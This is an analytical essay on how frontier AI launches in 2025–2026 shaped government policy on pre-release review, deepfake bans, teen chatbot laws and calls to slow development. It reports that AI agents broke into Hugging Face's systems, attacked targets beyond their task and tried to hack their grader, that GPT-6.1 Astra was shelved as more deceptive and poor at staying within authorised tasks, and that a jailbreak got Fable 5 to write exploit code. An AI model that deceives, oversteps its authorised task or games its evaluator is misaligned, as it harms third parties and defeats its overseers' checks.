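Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. The public therefore got a restricted model of this class nine weeks after Anthropic had withheld the first one.

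It kept the model for three days. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to switch the models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the directive. The government did not publish the directive.

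The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that they had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the exercise with older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

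The department restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). He used the word "approve" even though the administration's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing.

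### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company affected. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the first group to about 20 companies. The limited release began on 26 June.

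OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, after a review by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and that Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

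### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final text with companies the next day.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. The framework leaves out open models. This is a large gap if the aim is to keep dangerous hacking skills from spreading, because a developer can't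 recall weights once people have copied them.

The secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes an industry concern that firms not briefed on the framework would know too little about it to opt in. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach", citing the Anthropic directive and the limits on GPT-5.6. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

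### Voluntary review or licensing

Adam Conner, a vice-president at the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. In the left-leaning think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he says the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The export controls showed companies what might happen if they did not cooperate, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits it did not want. He adds that a president with this power could favour one company over another, or give a political ally early access, without anybody finding out.

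The same charge came from the other side of politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls predicting, when Trump signed the order, that it would create an involuntary approval system, and considers the events of June proof. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the ban on mandatory licensing but warned, on the day of the signing, that classified tests could still turn officials into gatekeepers. The Federation of American Scientists, by contrast, describes the framework as voluntary and as the first federal one for reviewing frontier models.

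The disagreement is easier to judge with the order's text beside the government's actions:

| | Text of the June order | What happened that summer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to take part | The developer's | OpenAI agreed to a request; Anthropic had to obey a directive |
| Early users | Government and developer choose them together | Government approved each of OpenAI's first customers |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | About a month of previews, then 13 days with selected customers only |
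| Power to stop a release | None | Export controls, under separate national security powers |

The critics are right that the government had more control over releases than the order gives it. But the Fable 5 case looks more like a product recall than a licence, because Anthropic didn't need permission to launch the model and the government stepped in only afterwards. GPT-5.6 is a better example for the critics, since officials decided who could have the model before the public did. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Nobody outside the talks can know whether a refusal would have led to a directive like the one Anthropic received, but OpenAI's managers must have considered the possibility. The whole system also depends on powers that the government used without publishing its reasons, so developers can't work out in advance what would trigger them.

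### Whether Mythos caused the change

Several officials said openly that Mythos had influenced them. Hassett told Fox Business that "Mythos is the first" of the models that would need such a process. MeriTalk reports that he also said an order would probably apply to Mythos first and that the White House was working on the issue "almost full time". E&E News, citing unnamed officials, reports that Bessent was privately unhappy with how slowly the administration was responding to the model. Researchers using process tracing would look for records like these, because officials named the suspected cause while they were drafting the policy, before anyone had a reason to oversimplify how it came about. The order itself does not name Mythos or Anthropic.

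Government testing before release is older than Mythos, however. Anthropic wrote in June that it had done such work with US agencies for "nearly two years". CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models, and it is unlikely to have done them all in the month after Mythos was announced. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the order as largely an extension of CAISI's existing agreements with developers. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained a proposal. Mythos seems to have moved it from a technical centre in the Commerce Department to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the president.

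The call between Vance, Bessent and the technology chiefs took place a week before the public announcement, so the announcement can't have caused it. Officials most likely already knew about the model. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes Mythos as the trigger for the call, and Anthropic had been talking to the government. If so, the model and the private briefings had much of the influence that observers credit to the public warning. The announcement still gave banks, reporters and members of Congress a name for the problem, and it probably made it harder for the White House to drop the subject after 21 May.

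Mythos doesn't explain why Trump refused to sign on that day and then signed twelve days later, but politics might. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in the president's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory, and Frazier and Rozenshtein point to his falling poll numbers. The shorter review period may also have won over some opponents of the order, which Bessent's faction had wanted throughout.

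Other events explain the later steps better than the April announcement. Commerce acted against Fable 5 because of the Amazon report. Its response may have been harsher because of a separate dispute, in which the Defense Department had been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk". GPT-5.6's own hacking skills were strong enough to have worried officials even if Mythos had never existed. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. Those break-ins can't explain why the government wrote a framework or why it finished in August, because the June order had already set the deadline. They may have changed the framework's contents, but nobody can check that while it is secret.

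Mythos brought the issue to Washington perhaps a few months earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing only about a third as much text. OpenAI announced that result less than three months after Anthropic's warning, so the US government would probably have faced the same question by the summer of 2026 without Mythos. Anthropic's decision to hold its model back gained that time and gave software companies a way to use it.

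Anthropic had much less influence on how the administration talked about the issue. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The order also presents security as a way to protect America's "global AI dominance". But the administration had been using that language for more than a year, so the company was probably adapting to the government's framing.

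### A warning or a marketing campaign

Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Anthropic was advertising its model's power, and it published a price for Glasswing members who used up their free allowance. Altman dismissed the approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald (2026). Within days, though, OpenAI restricted access to its own specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

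In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to the law firm Jones Walker. In April 2026 he still told podcast listeners to ask whether Anthropic was scaring people as a tactic, but he said they should "take this seriously" when it came to hacking, Fortune (2026) reported. He then helped to stop the May order, which shows that a person can accept a company's warning and still reject the policy that follows from it.

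Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, also disagreed with the sceptics. On the day of the announcement, he wrote that the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on what the model could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The figure comes from Anthropic, but companies are usually reluctant to disclose flaws in their own software. OpenAI also used Mythos Preview as the comparison when it wanted to show how good GPT-5.6 was at hacking tasks, and a competitor has no reason to overstate a rival's abilities.

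This evidence does not show whether withholding the model prevented any attacks. A count of flaws does not show how many of them criminals would have found and used, and Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, which would have tested this. OpenAI caught up in under three months, which supports both readings. Anthropic was right that such skills would spread quickly, but a sceptic can answer that so short a lead was a modest reason for so dramatic an announcement. I would not expect the two explanations to exclude each other, because a company can issue a justified warning while knowing that it is good for business.

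### How the government came to shape releases

According to Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, and said it had worked closely with the government beforehand. So although Anthropic had chosen its first partners itself, it needed at least the government's goodwill to add more.

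The June directive put Anthropic in an awkward position, because the company had to persuade officials that one particular jailbreak was minor after telling them in April that models of this class could severely damage economies and national security. Both statements can be true, but telling a minor jailbreak from a serious one takes technical judgement, and developers had no agreed scale for doing so. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. If the government adopts the scale, companies will have both raised the issue and written the test officials use to judge it.

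Neither company opposed government involvement as such. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June directive met none of those standards. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases across the industry. OpenAI complied with the request on GPT-5.6 but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. It called the arrangement a short-term step towards a repeatable process.

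Anthropic has also promised the government more than the order asks for. It will give officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and will provide staff and computing power for their tests. It says it worked with the administration on the order's approach for ten weeks up to 30 June, starting about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. Its influence therefore went beyond agenda-setting. After raising the issue, it worked with officials while they decided how to respond, and the same officials then restricted its product.

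### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, with much less effect on policy. The company had planned to release it in October but shelved it because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

A policy measure followed within days. By 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. The timing suggests a link to Astra, though a meeting between a president and several chief executives usually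 takes longer than a few days to arrange. AI agents had also carried out break-ins over the summer, and company leaders had called in September for development to slow. No official is on record naming Astra as a reason for the accord, in contrast to what Hassett said about Mythos in May.

The Mythos announcement was more likely to prompt a response than OpenAI's. Anthropic warned about flaws in other people's software, so banks and software companies had to act whether or not they trusted the company. OpenAI reported a fault in its own product and withheld the product, so officials had nothing urgent to do. Anthropic also had a programme that the government could join or block.

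The review system that grew out of Mythos may be poorly suited to a case like Astra's. The first warning to reach the president was about hacking, and the government built the review in the June order around tests of hacking ability. Astra could well have qualified for review, since OpenAI had warned in August that it might reach the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity. But the reported reasons for shelving it were deception and disobedience, and the order includes no instruction to measure either.

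## Launches that raised issues their makers did not choose

Anthropic could focus the debate over Mythos on software flaws because it described the danger before most outsiders had seen the model. Other developers had less control over the debates their products started. The debate over DeepSeek's R1 became one about American rivalry with China. xAI's Grok led to an EU ban on tools that digitally undress people in photographs, and the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots led US states to regulate those products.

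### DeepSeek R1 and the race with China

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it roughly matched the best such model OpenAI sold at the time. DeepSeek published the weights and offered a free app. It had also reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on, a figure that excluded earlier experiments and the cost of buying chips.

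A week later the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March OpenAI told the White House that R1 showed how narrow America's lead had become.

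The idea that AI is a race with China is older than R1. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. On 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release but before the market panic, Trump signed an order on preserving American dominance in AI and asked for an action plan within 180 days. His staff can hardly have written that order in response to R1. The plan came out in July under the title *Winning the Race*, which it might well have had without DeepSeek, and its opening line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI.

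R1's influence is easier to see in the plan's details. The plan recommended that officials test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. That September, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published tests of DeepSeek's models and concluded that the models lagged behind American ones and were easier for attackers to hijack. The plan also called for leading American open models, a natural response to a Chinese model that anyone could download. By the test set out at the start, R1 probably didn't put rivalry with China on the government agenda, but it may have changed what officials decided to do about that rivalry.

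DeepSeek took little part in the policy debate that followed its launch. When Italy's data protection authority asked how the app handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority blocked the app, and by early February Texas and Australia had banned it from government devices.

### Kimi K3 and the same argument in 2026

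Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, set off a similar reaction in July 2026. ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that ranked first in one public test of coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5. Moonshot unveiled it shortly before President Xi Jinping opened an AI conference in Shanghai. In *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, O'Brien (2026) thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. Xi told the conference that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation".

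Americans mostly discussed Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of a race, and disagreed about why they might be losing. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected some of the reactions, which included arguments for four different policies, none of them Moonshot's. David Sacks, who had helped stop the May order on pre-release review, wrote that this was "how you lose the AI race" and blamed regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, compared American companies' trillion-dollar spending with China's and wanted Congress to investigate. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips.

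The White House framework for reviewing models, finished in August, weakened Sacks's argument because it excluded open models and so would not have covered K3 even if an American company had built it. But his remarks came about a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 following a government review, when people were debating how burdensome such reviews were.

K3 also started a debate about banning Chinese open models, Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. At the end of July, the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) considered restrictions very possible but argued that they would backfire, since developers everywhere else could still use the models. It also pointed out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had used a Chinese open model to help defend itself against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems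 that month. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an overreaction "shockingly similar" to the one in 2025, O'Brien reported. K3 clearly revived the race framing, but it is much less clear that it changed policy.

### Grok and the ban on nudification tools

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok. Grok runs inside X, Musk's social network, so when users gave it a photograph of a real person and a short instruction, the altered picture would appear in public. Within days, people were using the feature to undress women and girls in photographs.

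The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images Grok posted, or 41%, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and estimated a total of about 3 million. The group found that 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, and applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it implies only about a hundred such images in the sample. Of the sexualised images of children in the sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

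Politicians responded before these estimates came out on 22 January. Anyone on X could see the pictures, including one of Sweden's deputy prime minister. On 8 January, liberal members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to the Commission's president about Grok, according to Rolland-Calligaro's *Grok's AI porn must stop* (2026). A week later, 57 MEPs, from the centre-right to the far left, asked for a ban on AI nudity apps under the AI Act (MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026)). The European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026), a briefing for a debate that month, names Grok as the reason for the debate.

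The Commission first used an existing law. On 26 January it opened an inquiry under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create (Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). In March it confirmed to MEPs that the AI Act did not ban nudification apps or apps that generate images of child sexual abuse (The Irish Times (2026), in *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law*). It had also missed its August 2025 deadline for reviewing the Act's list of banned practices.

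The EU was already considering a suitable bill, the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that the ban "was never meant to be part" of the negotiations on the bill. France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole package without it, and on 10 March the member states added it to their position (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*). The threat mattered because, without the package, the Act's high-risk duties would have applied from August. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

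Lawmakers repeatedly cited Grok before the ban passed, but the law itself doesn't mention it. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the package, told Politico that the controversy showed the need for a longer list of banned practices, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers only to the "widespread use" of such systems when it gives reasons for the ban. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, its press release on the final vote, doesn't mention Grok either. These omissions mean little, because laws rarely name the company that prompted them.

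The ban's scope is better evidence. It covers tools that companies build for making such images, and any other system where the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators needed the second part to cover a general chatbot like Grok, but would not have needed it for specialised nudification apps alone. In Britain, a statement to Parliament in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026) criticised the government's planned ban for applying only to products made for the purpose.

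xAI's first answer to reporters was "legacy media lies". It later limited image editing to paying subscribers, and then said it would block illegal content in the places where it was illegal. The Associated Press found that free users could still edit pictures after that announcement (PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal*).

The ban is only days old and has had little visible effect so far. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable after it took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper means of enforcing it (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that Europe needed a new rule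 as much as it needed to enforce its existing ones. X had filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act without assessing Grok in any of them, and the Commission's inquiry was still open in early December.

### Chatbots, teenagers and the companion-chatbot laws

The debate about teenagers and chatbots arose from more than one launch. Teenagers confided in both ChatGPT, a general assistant, and Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI character, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

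The families' lawsuits revealed private conversations that few people outside the companies would otherwise have known about. According to the office of California legislator Buffy Wicks (2026), court filings showed that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he had. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT presented his suicidal thoughts as legitimate (Henderson, 2025, *Landmark AI Chatbot Bill, Addressing Youth Risks, Moves to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). OpenAI has denied in court that it was responsible for his death. A complaint gives only one side's account, and suicide seldom has one cause.

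California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, was introduced in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, so his case can't have prompted it. Garcia's case may have, and she campaigned for the bill. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots* reports that the bill gained momentum after Adam's death. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill.

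The Raines' influence on the next law is easier to trace. In April 2026 Maria Raine, Adam's mother, went to Sacramento to support two new bills and told reporters, "Nothing happened. No one was notified" (ArcaMax). One of the bills, SB 1119, became law on 10 September. It requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, limit how long minors can use it, and have safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). California named the law after Adam. The office of Steve Padilla, one of its authors, said that families had worked with legislators throughout.

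The families' lawsuits had more influence than the judges' rulings. One ruling that did matter came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Journalists kept the issue in the news and reported on the lobbying. McQue's (2026) NPR story, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, described Juliana Peralta, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. McQue also found that companies were trying to write state rules that would exempt some of their main products.

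The issue has spread well beyond California, partly because the federal government has tolerated state laws on child safety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

OpenAI's position changed during the campaign. In October 2025, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a release from the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had written the bill that Newsom vetoed, accused the company of opposing child safety laws. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it "strongly supports" SB 1119 (OpenAI, 2026). Ten days earlier, it had launched ChatGPT for Teens with its own safeguards. A legal requirement costs a company less once it has built much of what the law demands. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* describes reports that Altman approached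 the governor before the bill passed, but it is unclear whether he had any part in changes to the text.

### Documented harms and a perceived rival

| Launch | Who pressed the issue | Main policy response | Time from launch | What it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Investors, officials, American competitors | Parts of the AI Action Plan | 6 months | A rival |
| Grok's image editing | MEPs, national governments, researchers | EU ban on nudification tools | Under 6 months to Parliament's final vote | A documented harm |
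| ChatGPT, in the case of teenagers | Bereaved families, state legislators | California's two chatbot laws | Nearly 3 years to the first law | A documented harm |

Visibility explains how quickly governments acted better than the severity of the harm does. The deaths of teenagers were the gravest of the three harms but drew the slowest legal response. Everyone could see Nvidia's share price and the pictures on X, whereas a teenager's conversations with a chatbot stayed private until a family published them. The Grok episode fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event more closely than ChatGPT's launch does, because the harm was sudden, fell on a definable group and became known to the public and officials at the same time.

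Policies aimed at a harm are also easier to evaluate than policies aimed at a rival. Researchers can count the nudification sites still open or check whether chatbot operators alert parents. If an American company stays ahead of DeepSeek, it is hard to tell whether the Action Plan contributed. If the company falls behind, people can blame regulation, immigration or chip smuggling, as they did with K3.

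### Learning while the stakes are low

OpenAI argues that society should encounter AI early because mistakes do less harm while systems are weak. The Grok case gives this some support. The AI Act had not banned nudification tools, the Commission had missed its own deadline for reconsidering the list of prohibited practices, and legislators acted only after they saw the problem in a popular product. Their ban also covers future systems, including ones much better at making nudified images than Grok was.

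But the stakes were low only for society as a whole. For a woman whose neighbours saw a fake nude picture of her, or for the Raines, they were about as high as they could be. Many of the people in the pictures had never used Grok, so they bore the cost of a release without even the benefit of the product. (Whether anyone may expose people to such risks without their consent is a separate question.)

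Nudification sites existed before Grok, so xAI could have known before launch what some users would do with an image editor. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A release that repeats a known harm on a larger scale may get legislators' attention, but that is a poor reason to skip safeguards.

OpenAI was in a much better position than the public to learn about problems with ChatGPT. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of users each week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, and some may have found it helpful. OpenAI published the estimate almost three years after launching ChatGPT and two months after the Raines sued.

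## Warnings, testimony and policy papers from company leaders

Company leaders also try to influence policy without releasing anything. On 16 May 2023, for example, five and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, Sam Altman testified before the US Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

### Altman's licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency with the power to grant and revoke licences for any AI project above a certain level of capability. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent audits to check that developers met the standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI, an approach similar to the one the European Commission took in 2021.

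Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading for regulation before. That September the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models. They also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for harm, which was not among Altman's three requests. Congress never passed such a law. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

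The subcommittee had called the 2023 hearing before Altman made any proposals, so his testimony didn't put AI on its agenda, though ChatGPT may have. He gave senators a possible response by proposing an agency to license AI models, but he shares credit for the idea of an agency with another witness, Gary Marcus, who also recommended one. Some senators then took up licensing, but Altman withdrew his support for it within two years.

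The idea later returned without his involvement. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff that would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. They note that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Schiff's bill therefore more likely came from the review system that grew out of Claude Mythos than from testimony given three and a half years earlier.

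### OpenAI's industrial policy paper

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which dealt mostly with the economy. It proposed creating a public wealth fund to give citizens a share of the gains from AI, shifting taxes from labour towards capital, and trialling a 32-hour working week without a cut in pay.

Critics objected that a company can propose ideas like these knowing they will fail. A new tax on capital had no obvious path through a Republican Congress, so OpenAI could look generous with little risk of having to pay it. The objection is hard to prove because it concerns what OpenAI's managers expected. A company could also propose a policy early in good faith, so that it is ready when passing it becomes politically possible.

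The company's next steps are a better test. The proposal is serious if the company drafts legislative text, finds sponsors and uses its political influence to push for the wealth fund. If its lobbyists work on other bills instead, the paper was mainly an attempt to frame the debate. It would still have had some effect, because a debate about how to share AI's profits assumes that companies will keep building AI and profiting from it.

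Anthropic made similar suggestions two months later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a policy essay in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the company's accompanying economic ideas, including capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net. Amodei's main proposal, that government should be able to stop dangerous models, attracted more attention. He thought even more aggressive rules might be necessary later. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

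### How slowing down became a respectable position

Calls to slow AI development began to spread among AI companies in the summer of 2026. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

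Employees went further than their managers on 28 July, when more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not call for a slowdown yet.

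On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was his alarm at the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

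His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors may not be free to agree on it by themselves.
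3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak models of that time. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he believed, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

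Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with the pause letter, whose signatories wanted a delay so that nobody would build the systems he now found alarming. It also supports part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, because he argues that researchers can learn things from current models that they could not have learned from earlier ones.

### Who backed Amodei, and who didn't

Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman and Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, responded favourably within a day or so. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, counts Google's leaders among those calling for a slower race. It was unusual for three or four fierce competitors to say roughly the same thing in one weekend, but agreeing required little of them, since only the first of the three steps involved a company acting by itself.

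David Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Bolt (2026) presented this as a decisive reply in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks had been arguing with Amodei for some time. In August he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune (2026) reported.

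Sacks's argument doesn't account for competition between companies. If one company slows down alone, it falls behind and another builds the dangerous model anyway. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down and still find it rational to keep going, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. An agreement would solve this, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a joint pause.

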